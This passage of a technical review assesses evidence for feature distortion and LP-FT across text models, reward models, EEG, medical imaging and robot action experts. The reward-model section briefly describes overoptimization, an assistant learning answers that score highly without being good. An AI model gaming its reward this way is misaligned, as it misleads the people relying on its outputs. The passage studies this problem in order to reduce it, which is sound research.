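Tomihari and Sato tested LP-FT on text in the same 2024 paper as their kernel analysis. They used RoBERTa-base, a variant of BERT with about 125 million weights, and gave it a new head for each task. They compared probing, fine-tuning, LP-FT, LoRA (which trains only small added matrices) and LP-LoRA (which fits the head by probing before LoRA begins). They trained for 10 epochs, kept the model from the epoch with the best validation results, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

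The table gives test accuracy in per cent on eight standard datasets whose training and test sentences come from the same source. The CoLA scores are instead correlations between predictions and labels, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Task | LP | FT | LP-FT | LoRA | LP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Does one statement follow from another? | 77.9 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| RTE | Does one statement follow from another? | 57.7 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 72.9 | 74.1 |
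| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 86.3 | 92.4 | 94.5 | 50.9 | 94.2 |
| WiC | Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 61.3 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 46.3 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 73.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| WSC | What does a pronoun refer to? | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 64.7 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 77.7 |

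LP-FT beat plain fine-tuning on five datasets, tied on one and trailed slightly on two. It led by about one point on average across the seven datasets scored by accuracy. The largest gain, 3.2 points on CB, is fewer than two of the 57 test examples. The gain was clearly larger than the variation between seeds only on SST-2.

The identical scores on WSC mean that no method learned anything useful there. The probe's head had shrunk almost to zero, with a norm of about 0.0002, so the networks were probably giving the same answer to every question. LoRA seems to have failed in the same way on SST-2 and MRPC, where it scored 50.9% and 68.4% with no variation between seeds. Starting LoRA from a probed head raised those scores to 94.2% and 87.8%. This is the largest benefit of probing in these experiments, but it came from getting training started and is only weak evidence about distortion. The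 learning rate may also have contributed, because Tomihari and Sato took LoRA's settings from earlier work but tuned the rate for LP-LoRA themselves.

On a larger task, sorting sentences from medical abstracts into five categories, the starting head made almost no difference. Fine-tuning scored 87.1%, LP-FT 87.0%, LoRA 87.1% and probing 82.6%.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar reviews

For OOD data, Tomihari and Sato used sentiment datasets from the BOSS benchmark. They trained on 3,000 Amazon product reviews and tested on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: DynaSent (built to be a hard test of sentiment), SemEval (tweets) and SST-5 (film reviews). Every dataset has three categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

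| Method | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 83.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| FT | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 | 57.1 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
| LP-LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 | 54.8 |

Tomihari and Sato conclude that LP-FT is more robust than fine-tuning on OOD data. Its accuracy was on average 0.7 points higher, compared with 9.6 points in the original image experiments, and it did worse than fine-tuning on SemEval. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 3 points across seeds, so the average difference could easily be due to chance.

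Probing did worse than fine-tuning on all three unfamiliar datasets, by 6.5 points on average. On images, Kumar and colleagues had found probing 6.9 points ahead. The language result is still consistent with the theory, because RoBERTa's features were not especially good for sentiment. Probing trailed fine-tuning by nearly 6 points even on new Amazon reviews.

LoRA had the highest average OOD accuracy, although on Amazon reviews it was 2.6 points less accurate than fine-tuning. Starting LoRA from a probed head instead of a random one raised accuracy on Amazon reviews by 2.1 points but lowered average OOD accuracy by 3.5, with a drop of 6.5 on tweets. One training set and one pretrained network are too few to show whether this happens generally.

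### Feature movement in text

Tomihari and Sato also measured the distance between each text's features before and after training. LP-FT reduced this distance by a factor of 3 to 12 on seven of nine training datasets, compared with plain fine-tuning. On CB it reduced the distance only from 21.1 to 11.5, and on WSC the reduction was even smaller.

Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the starting heads by factors from 0.1 to 100. LP-FT with a large head generally moved the features less than fine-tuning from a random head did, except on CB. They suggest that CB may be an exception because it has only 225 training examples.

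Probing raised the head's norm from below 1 to between 11 and 132 on eight of the nine datasets, while plain fine-tuning left it below 1. This is consistent with the kernel analysis, which proposed that a large head lets the network fit its labels with little change to the features. The measurements do not show that smaller changes improve accuracy. LP-FT reduced movement most on MRPC but was half a point less accurate than fine-tuning there. Its largest accuracy gain was on CB, where the reduction in movement was among the smallest.

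The sentiment data can also be used to test whether features move unevenly. The table shows the average feature movement after training on Amazon reviews, next to the average OOD accuracy.

| Method | Movement, Amazon (ID) | Movement, average of three OOD sets | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 19.4 | 17.7 | 56.4 |
| LoRA | 11.6 | 7.7 | 58.3 |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | 2.2 | 57.1 |
| LP-LoRA | 2.2 | 2.2 | 54.8 |

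Under plain fine-tuning, the features of Amazon reviews moved slightly further than those of the other texts, as Kumar and colleagues would predict, but in another of the paper's tables the SST-5 features moved further than the Amazon ones. Under LoRA the gap was much wider, with OOD features moving only about two-thirds as far as the Amazon ones, yet LoRA had the highest OOD accuracy. The two methods that began with a probe moved the features by similarly small amounts, but one had the second-highest OOD accuracy and the other the lowest. In this experiment, neither the amount of movement nor the size of the gap tracked the loss of accuracy.

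There is also evidence that plain fine-tuning improved the features for unfamiliar text. Tomihari and Sato computed Fisher's discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between categories in feature space with the spread within each category. A higher ratio means a linear head can separate the categories more easily. Fine-tuning on Amazon reviews raised the ratio on all three OOD sets, for example from 16.9 to 22.6 on SST-5. Tomihari and Sato write that LP-FT gave higher ratios than plain fine-tuning on OOD data, which would suggest more robust features, but their figures show this only for DynaSent. Plain fine-tuning had the higher ratio on SemEval and SST-5.

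### The kernel approximation and overconfidence

Tomihari and Sato checked the kernel approximation by fitting classifiers directly to the kernels. On CB, the kernel classifier scored 79.8% with a random head and 86.3% with a probed one. The trained networks scored 81.4% and 84.6%, so the approximation predicted both the accuracy level and the direction of the difference fairly well. On RTE, which has two categories, the kernel classifiers scored 53.0% and 51.2%, barely better than guessing, while the trained networks scored about 75%. Each kernel used at most 250 examples, and RTE has 2,241 training examples, so the failure may come partly from the smaller sample. Still, the kernel explanation is well supported on text only for a very small dataset.

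The RTE results gave little support to the idea that large heads make networks overconfident, but the other datasets give somewhat more. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger after LP-FT than after plain fine-tuning on six of the eight. On BoolQ it was 18.9 points after LP-FT and 13.6 after fine-tuning, and temperature scaling reduced these gaps to 2.4 and 1.8. Temperature scaling worked less well on CoLA, leaving gaps of 9.5 points after LP-FT and 4.5 after fine-tuning.

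### How much a linear probe can read from a language model

Probing's poor results on RoBERTa fit what Peters, Ruder and Smith found with BERT in 2019, and much larger models show a similar gap between probing and fine-tuning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports experiments with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The researchers also compared fine-tuning with linear probes on the strong model's final features. With correct labels, the probes scored 72% on average over a set of language tasks, and fine-tuning scored 82%. The researchers conclude that the final features do not represent the best solution to most tasks in a fully linear form.

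The same experiment also tested LP-FT in reverse order. The researchers fine-tuned the strong model on the weaker model's imperfect labels, then froze it and fitted a probe on correct labels. This scored 78%, closing 60% of the gap between probing and fine-tuning. Training on flawed labels had thus made the features more useful to a linear head, even though the network's own answers were less accurate. The paper compares this to Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that a network whose predictions were biased by misleading cues still had features from which a new head could predict the right answer.

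The comparison covers five strategies, but not LP-FT. It also includes no separate OOD accuracy, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning damages features for unfamiliar text. It is still relevant to the theory's condition on probing. If a large language model's pretrained features do not encode the answer linearly, a frozen network loses much accuracy even without a shift in the data, and the probed head that starts LP-FT leaves many errors for the second stage to correct.

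### Reward models

A reward model scores answers so that a training program can teach an assistant to write better ones. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Engineers usually build it from a language model by attaching a new head that outputs a single number. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

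L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first answer is better. A difference of 1, for example, gives 73%.

The random head matters here because it sets the direction in which early training steps push the features. If r(x, y) = v·g(x, y), where v is the head and g the features, each step pushes the features of the preferred answer along v and those of the rejected answer the opposite way, by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct choice. At the start, p is usually about one half, so the push is strong, but its direction is unrelated to the quality of the answers because v is random.

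Reward models also need to be accurate on OOD data, because as the assistant trains, it writes answers unlike those that people compared. It can learn to produce answers that score highly without being good, a failure called overoptimization. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to feature distortion from the random head, citing Kumar and colleagues.

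Yang and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. They compared training the network with freezing it and training only a head. The head in their frozen version had a nonlinear layer, so it is not strictly a linear probe. In their main experiments, they trained the unfrozen models with LoRA. The training data were pairs of answers from a large collection called Unified-Feedback. The OOD tests were HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements of answers to a set of questions called MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the right answer. GRM is Yang and colleagues' own method.

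| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained from a random head | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained from a random head | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
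| 400,000 | Trained from a random head | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, the trained model was more accurate than the frozen one on ID data but 3.7 points less accurate on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues say this shows the harm from distorted features, and they describe the trained model's OOD results as worse, but the two models were equally accurate on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs or more, the trained model was more accurate on every test.

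The frozen model barely improved with 50 times as much data, so its features seem to have limited it. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the trained model's greater capacity to fit a large dataset. As with the small image sets in FACT, the linear theory and ordinary overfitting would both predict this pattern. The evidence for distortion in reward models therefore comes from one test set at one data size. The comparison also lacks an LP-FT model, which would show whether a better starting head helps.

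GRM keeps the language model's original output layer next to the new reward head, and both read the same features. While the reward head learns from the comparisons, the output layer continues to learn to write the preferred answers. The total loss is

(1 − α) L + α L_text, where L_text = −log σ(β log π(y₁ | x)).

π(y₁ | x) is the probability that the output layer gives to the preferred answer, and Yang and colleagues set α to 0.01 and β to 0.1. The text loss is meant to keep the features useful for writing while the network adapts. It resembles Lipsum-FT, the penalty that stopped CLIP's image features from changing in directions that texts describe. But GRM lets the features move away from their pretrained values, and it keeps the random reward head.

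GRM was the most accurate method in every block of the table, and it gained more on OOD data than on ID data in most comparisons. Part of this gain may come from GRM's default reward head, which has a nonlinear layer, unlike the ordinary reward model's. Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head on RewardBench, a broader set of comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 training pairs, GRM scored 78.3% and the ordinary reward model 68.2%. With 400,000 pairs, the scores were 79.5% and 76.3%, so GRM helped more with less training data.

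GRM also reduced overoptimization. Yang and colleagues had a model write up to 405 answers to each prompt, chose the one that a reward model scored highest, and rated it with a separate, better-trained reward model. With reward models built on Mistral, the chosen answers reached an average rating of 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the ordinary reward model.

These gains fit the idea that fine-tuning harms OOD accuracy by damaging useful features, but they could have other causes. The text loss also gives the network a second way to learn which answers people prefer, and Yang and colleagues list protection against overfitting as a separate benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a related result. A strong reward model trained on a weak model's labels usually recovered only about 10% of the accuracy gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. When the researchers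 first trained the strong model to generate the text of the comparison data, without the preference labels, it recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. The language model adapted to the new text with its old output layer before reward training began. The researchers' explanation was that this extra step makes the task more prominent in the features, which is different from protecting them.

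### Changes without a new head

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) summarises earlier studies of which layers of a language model change most in fine-tuning. Almost all of them used BERT or its relatives. Amil Merchant and colleagues found in 2020 that the later layers of BERT change more than the early ones. Nadir Durrani and colleagues found in 2021 that linguistic knowledge is spread over many layers before fine-tuning and concentrated in the lower layers afterwards. If a randomly initialised head caused the changes near the output, those changes should shrink when no layer is randomly initialised.

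Billa's experiments avoid a random head by using only tasks that need the model's pretrained output layer or no head at all. He fine-tuned 15 language models, with between 125 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in 240 runs. The tasks included predicting the next token, filling in missing tokens, and SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. He passed 290 fixed texts through each model before and after training and compared the internal vectors at seven depths. His main measure, Procrustes distance, is calculated after rotating one set of vectors to best fit the other, so it ignores rotations, which a new head could undo. It ranges from 0 for no change to about 1.41.

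In 189 of 190 runs with ordinary optimizer settings, the change increased towards the output. A random head is therefore not needed to explain why the last layers change most. The final layer's share of the total change varied by model, from 42% in BERT-base to 99% in GPT-2. The slope tended to be steeper when the new task differed more from the pretraining task, though with nine models this evidence is modest.

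Part of the pattern arises because layers close to the output receive larger updates. To remove this effect, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights changed by the same fraction of their size at each step. The table shows the slope of change with depth for some of the runs, where a positive slope means that later layers changed more.

| Model | Task | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal updates |
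|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Filling in missing tokens | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 | Predicting the next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| CodeGen-350M | Predicting the next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Predicting the next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The slope persisted in most runs on BERT, OPT and GPT-2, whose layers compute attention and feed-forward one after the other. In Pythia and CodeGen, which compute them in parallel, it usually disappeared or reversed. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, both kinds of model kept a positive slope when trained on next-token prediction, so the difference may be limited to small models. Billa concludes that the concentration near the output has several causes.

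This evidence concerns uneven changes across layers, whereas feature distortion concerns uneven changes across inputs. Billa used one fixed set of texts, did not compare familiar with unfamiliar ones, and measured representations instead of OOD accuracy. The results show that fine-tuning can change a language model's features considerably without a random head, but they don't show whether those changes do any harm.

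For a text generator, the nearest equivalent of LP-FT would be to train a small added part first, such as a learned prompt (a short sequence of vectors placed before the input), and then the whole network. The prompt could learn what is specific to the new task, such as the answer format, before the other weights change. The output layer already fits the features, so any benefit would have to come from the smaller error signal left after the prompt is trained.

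Ordinary prompting does not change the weights. On seven language tasks, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared fine-tuning with prompts that contained five worked examples. The prompts did poorly at most model sizes, but for the largest models they were competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

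## Tests on brain signals, medical images and robot control

Researchers in fields that Kumar and colleagues did not study now cite feature distortion when fine-tuning makes a pretrained network worse. These citations are weak evidence, because someone who already knows a result can usually find an explanation that fits it. A test must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. Researchers can measure features before and after training, or they can change the starting head or block its gradients while keeping the rest of the training the same. The EEG study below cites the mechanism without testing it. Several robotics groups changed how a new, untrained module affects the pretrained layers, but they judged the outcome mainly by what the robots did.

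### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several groups have pretrained networks on large collections of unlabelled recordings, and others adapt them to tasks such as screening for depression or telling which movement a person is imagining. The number and position of the electrodes differ between datasets. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of converting a recording to the layout that a network expects, using five pretrained networks and five tasks. They tested most combinations both with the pretrained weights frozen and with full fine-tuning.

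The design allowed 109 comparisons between a frozen probe and fine-tuning, and fine-tuning scored more than a point lower in 28 of them. The losses depended on the network. EEGPT, which has 25 million weights, did worse after fine-tuning in 19 of 24 combinations, and the average change over all 24 was a drop of 5.1 points. CBraMod, which has 5 million, did better in 19 of 25 and gained 5.9 points on average.

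Fine-tuning lowered EEGPT's accuracy most when the network used its own method of reading the electrodes. On PhysioNet, which has four kinds of movement, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 34.0%, where guessing gives 25%. On TUEV, which has six kinds of event in clinical recordings, it fell from 35.2% to 19.5%, where guessing gives 16.7%. Kokate and colleagues had considered whether an added conversion layer interferes with the network's own handling of electrodes. These runs had no such layer, so they concluded that fine-tuning had degraded the pretrained features. They attributed this to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe, which they expect to be worst when the features are nearly ideal and the training set is small.

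Several details weaken this argument. EEGPT's method includes a projection that the researchers train on the task's labels, so a new layer sat in front of the pretrained ones. The linear theory does not cover that case. The features were also far from ideal, since CBraMod reached 61.0% on PhysioNet and 44.0% on TUEV. Finally, all five networks shared one learning rate for fine-tuning. A rate that suits CBraMod may be too high for EEGPT, which would explain a fall almost to the level of guessing. Even CBraMod collapsed in one combination, from 39.4% to 16.7% on TUEV, the score of a network that always gives the same answer.

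Kokate and colleagues write that they "observe the distortion" on the basis of a fall in accuracy. They did not measure features or run LP-FT, which they name as a possible remedy. For most of the tasks, the test recordings came from people who were not in the training set, which is a mild shift. The paper reports no accuracy on new recordings from people in the training set, so its results don't show whether EEGPT improved on those people while getting worse on new ones, which is the pattern the theory describes.

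The results for BENDR, the largest network, agree with the theory about poor features. Its frozen features did no better than guessing, and fine-tuning never made it worse, though a score at the level of guessing has little room to fall. The theory is less helpful in explaining why the scores of EEGPT and CBraMod moved in opposite directions, since both networks received the same data, learning rate and kind of random head. Kokate and colleagues suggest that EEGPT's pretraining objective left it more fragile, but they had no separate evidence of fragility before they saw the losses.

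### Medical images

Medical imaging has the distribution shift that the theory requires. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, a review by Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), describes variation between institutions, scanners and patient populations as a critical bottleneck that limits even the best systems. MRI scans vary with the machine and its settings, and ultrasound image quality depends on who holds the probe.

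The condition that the pretrained features already suit the task is harder to meet with medical images, because many networks learned from everyday photographs. Medical images are often grey, noisy, low in contrast and three-dimensional. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in photographs, does poorly on the pancreas and the spine without fine-tuning. According to Phuntsho and colleagues, fine-tuning it on expert-labelled images improves it significantly. For such a network, the theory gives no reason to expect frozen features to do better than fine-tuning, even when the images come from a new hospital. But medical datasets also tend to be small, and the theory favours probing when the training examples span few directions. Knowing only that the data are medical is therefore not enough to predict which method will do better.

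Camelyon, the tissue-slide task in Kumar, Shen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers, tests models on slides from a hospital not in the training data. Fine-tuning with AdamW beat linear probing there by 3 points, so there was no loss of accuracy relative to linear probing for a better starting head to prevent. The published averages and the differences on the other four datasets imply that LP-FT changed the fine-tuning result by at most about a point.

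### Attaching an untrained module to a pretrained model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Engineers usually build one from a backbone, a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. Many then attach an action expert, a smaller network that starts with random weights and learns to turn the backbone's representations into continuous motor commands. The backbone can already recognize objects such as spoons and drawers, and engineers want to preserve that ability while the robot learns to move.

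The action expert plays the role of the random head in Kumar and colleagues' account, because its error signal passes back into pretrained layers. But it is a deep network that takes input from many layers of the backbone, and it may have hundreds of millions of weights. The theorems are about linear networks, so only the general idea carries over.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the problem at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Their expert learns by flow matching. During training, a program mixes a recorded sequence of actions a with random noise ω to get τa + (1 − τ)ω, where τ is between 0 and 1. The expert's output f has to predict the difference between the noise and the actions, so the loss is

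‖ω − a − f‖².

At run time, the expert turns pure noise into a sequence of robot movements in a few steps. Gradient descent on this loss changes both the backbone and the expert, because f depends on both. At the start of training, the expert's weights contain no information about which backbone features matter for movement, so the gradients that pass through it change the backbone in largely arbitrary ways.

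Driess and colleagues illustrate the harm with π0, an earlier model that they built on. When they told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. They write that interference from the action expert's gradients "presumably" causes such failures. This explanation has since become standard. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), an untrained action expert can damage the backbone's semantic knowledge and slow training.

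### Blocking the gradients

The simplest way to protect the features is to freeze the backbone, as in linear probing. Driess and colleagues found that this does not work, with scores as low as 0%, because current vision-language models have not learned from robot data and their features lack what the expert needs. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) similarly reports that frozen features were almost unusable with a small action head and of limited use with a stronger one. In the theory's terms, the feature error is too large for linear probing to work.

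Driess and colleagues therefore let the backbone learn from everything except the expert. The two parts meet only in the attention layers, where the expert compares its own queries with the backbone's keys and collects a weighted mixture of the backbone's values. Their change, called a stop-gradient and written sg, leaves these numbers as they are when the model computes an action but treats them as constants when it computes gradients. The expert's output from an attention layer becomes

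E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a,

where V_b and V_a are the values from the backbone and the expert, and P_ab and P_aa are the weights that the expert gives them. The keys that determine P_ab get the same treatment. The gradient of the flow-matching loss with respect to the backbone is then exactly zero.

A backbone cut off in this way would learn nothing about robots, so Driess and colleagues also train it to predict the same actions as discrete tokens, just as it learned to predict words. They also train it to answer questions about images and to caption them. They call the combined method knowledge insulation. It adds about 20% to the computation in each training step.

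The recipe scored highest in most of the tests on real robots. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to perform similarly at clearing a table. When putting items into a drawer in a kitchen that was not in the training data, the insulated model completed more of the task and followed instructions better. The gains were less clear on public benchmarks. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with unfamiliar objects, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO, an insulated model that had trained on no other robot data scored 0.2 to 1.6 points below π0. LIBERO tests robots on tasks they have practised, so damaged knowledge has little effect on the scores.

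π0 lacks the action tokens and the image questions as well as the stop-gradient, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient. A fairer comparison removes only the stop-gradient. That model followed instructions worse in the drawer task, and it completed less of the table-clearing task when trained on many kinds of robot. But a model without the stop-gradient could still follow instructions well if it kept training on images and text. This extra training mattered most for objects absent from the robot data.

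Driess and colleagues also trained a model that sends actions through the backbone's own layers, so that the only new weights are small projections at the input and output. It followed instructions better than π0, which has a large expert that starts untrained. This is what one would expect if random modules cause the harm. The result supports the part of the distortion claim that blames an untrained module, but it equally supports the older explanation, that large and arbitrary updates destroy useful features. The researchers measured behaviour, usually in ten trials per task, and did not compare how features of familiar and unfamiliar scenes changed.

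### When blocking removes a useful signal

Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, tested the stop-gradient and the action tokens separately by training a driving model with and without each. Every version continued to train on images and text. They also varied the order of training, either training the backbone and expert together throughout or training one of them alone for the first third of the steps. The table gives average progress along the route in 827 simulated driving scenes, where higher is better.

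| Order of training | With tokens, blocked | With tokens, not blocked | No tokens, blocked | No tokens, not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Backbone first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

Letting the expert's gradients reach the backbone gave better or practically equal progress in all six comparisons. The advantage was largest when the backbone had no action tokens to learn from, because the gradients were then its only direct information about future movement. Blocking the gradients protects the backbone from harmful updates but also removes useful information, which the action tokens partly replace.

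If the expert's gradients distorted the backbone in the way that Kumar and colleagues describe, blocking them should help most in unusual scenes. Hancock and colleagues also measured the error in predicted paths on 1,434 ordinary scenes and 273 out-of-distribution ones. When both parts were trained together without action tokens, models with unblocked gradients had 26% less error than models with blocked gradients on the ordinary scenes and 24% less on the unusual ones. With tokens, blocking made little difference on either set. Unblocked gradients did not consistently worsen the backbone's written explanations of its driving either. With tokens and both parts trained together, 64.7% of explanations passed an automatic check when gradients were blocked and 64.9% when they were not.

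The results on simulated robot arms conflict more sharply with those of Driess and colleagues. Hancock and colleagues rebuilt π0.5, the successor to π0, and trained it with action tokens. It completed 19.5% of the steps in three tasks with blocked gradients and 30.7% without blocking. When trained without tokens, it completed 10.3% and 32.9%, respectively. A published π0.5 model that used blocking scored 40.0%, but it was trained on far more robot data and evaluated separately.

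These experiments do not show that an untrained expert is harmless. Every version kept learning from images and text, which Driess and colleagues had found to preserve the ability to follow language instructions even without the stop-gradient. Some of the models trained in stages without the stop-gradient also caused more collisions, although they went as far or further along the route. Hancock and colleagues ran each version once, tested only in simulation, and state that they did not establish the mechanism. But they did test a prediction of the usual account, and it failed under conditions close to those in which people build such models.

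### Training the new module first

In robotics, the natural counterpart of LP-FT is to train the expert against a frozen backbone and then train both. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *APT*, but also hid the instruction from the expert in the first stage, so that it would learn which movements suit a scene before learning to choose the one that matches the instruction. Robot data pair hundreds of images with a single sentence, and the researchers argue that this leads a randomly initialized expert to ignore the sentence and then pass misleading gradients to the backbone. Their argument combines feature distortion with simplicity bias, where the images are the easy cue.

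The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated pick-and-place tasks.

| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together from a random expert | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Random expert, gradients blocked | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Expert first, then gradients blocked | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Expert first, then together | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

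When both parts were trained together, training the expert first raised success on new objects from 56% to 84%. Blocking the gradients from a randomly initialized expert gained only 2 points. Blocking left the backbone with no training signal in these runs, which effectively froze it, and success on new containers fell by 26 points. When the expert was trained first, letting its gradients reach the backbone gave a success rate on new objects 10 points higher than blocking them. This fits Kumar and colleagues' idea that whether fine-tuning hurts depends more on the new part's starting point than on changing the pretrained part. On the hardest test, which also had new surroundings, blocking was still 4 points ahead.

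*When to Switch* (2026) post-trained a robot model with its backbone either frozen or trained along with the expert. Training the backbone raised average success from 33.0% to 38.9%. The gain was 3.8 points on familiar tasks and 10 to 12 points on tests with changed instructions or textures, so it was largest on shifted data, where distortion should do damage. The backbone may have benefited from training because the expert already worked when post-training began.

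Two other groups found little benefit from the two-stage order. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, trained the expert for 40,000 steps with the backbone frozen and then trained everything for 200,000. After further training on a few demonstrations of each LIBERO task, this model succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a model that skipped the first stage. The tests used those same tasks, so they did not measure performance on unfamiliar ones. In the driving experiments of Hancock and colleagues, training the expert first and then letting its gradients reach the backbone scored 0.625 with action tokens, compared with 0.703 for training both parts together. Without the tokens, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.604 and 0.601. The expert-first backbone had trained for 200,000 steps instead of 300,000, which may account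 for part of the difference.

Neither Wang's group nor Hancock's group reports hiding the instruction in the first stage, so the large gain in *APT* may come as much from hiding this easy cue as from replacing random weights. Xu and colleagues could separate the two effects by running their first stage with the instruction visible and testing on the same new objects.
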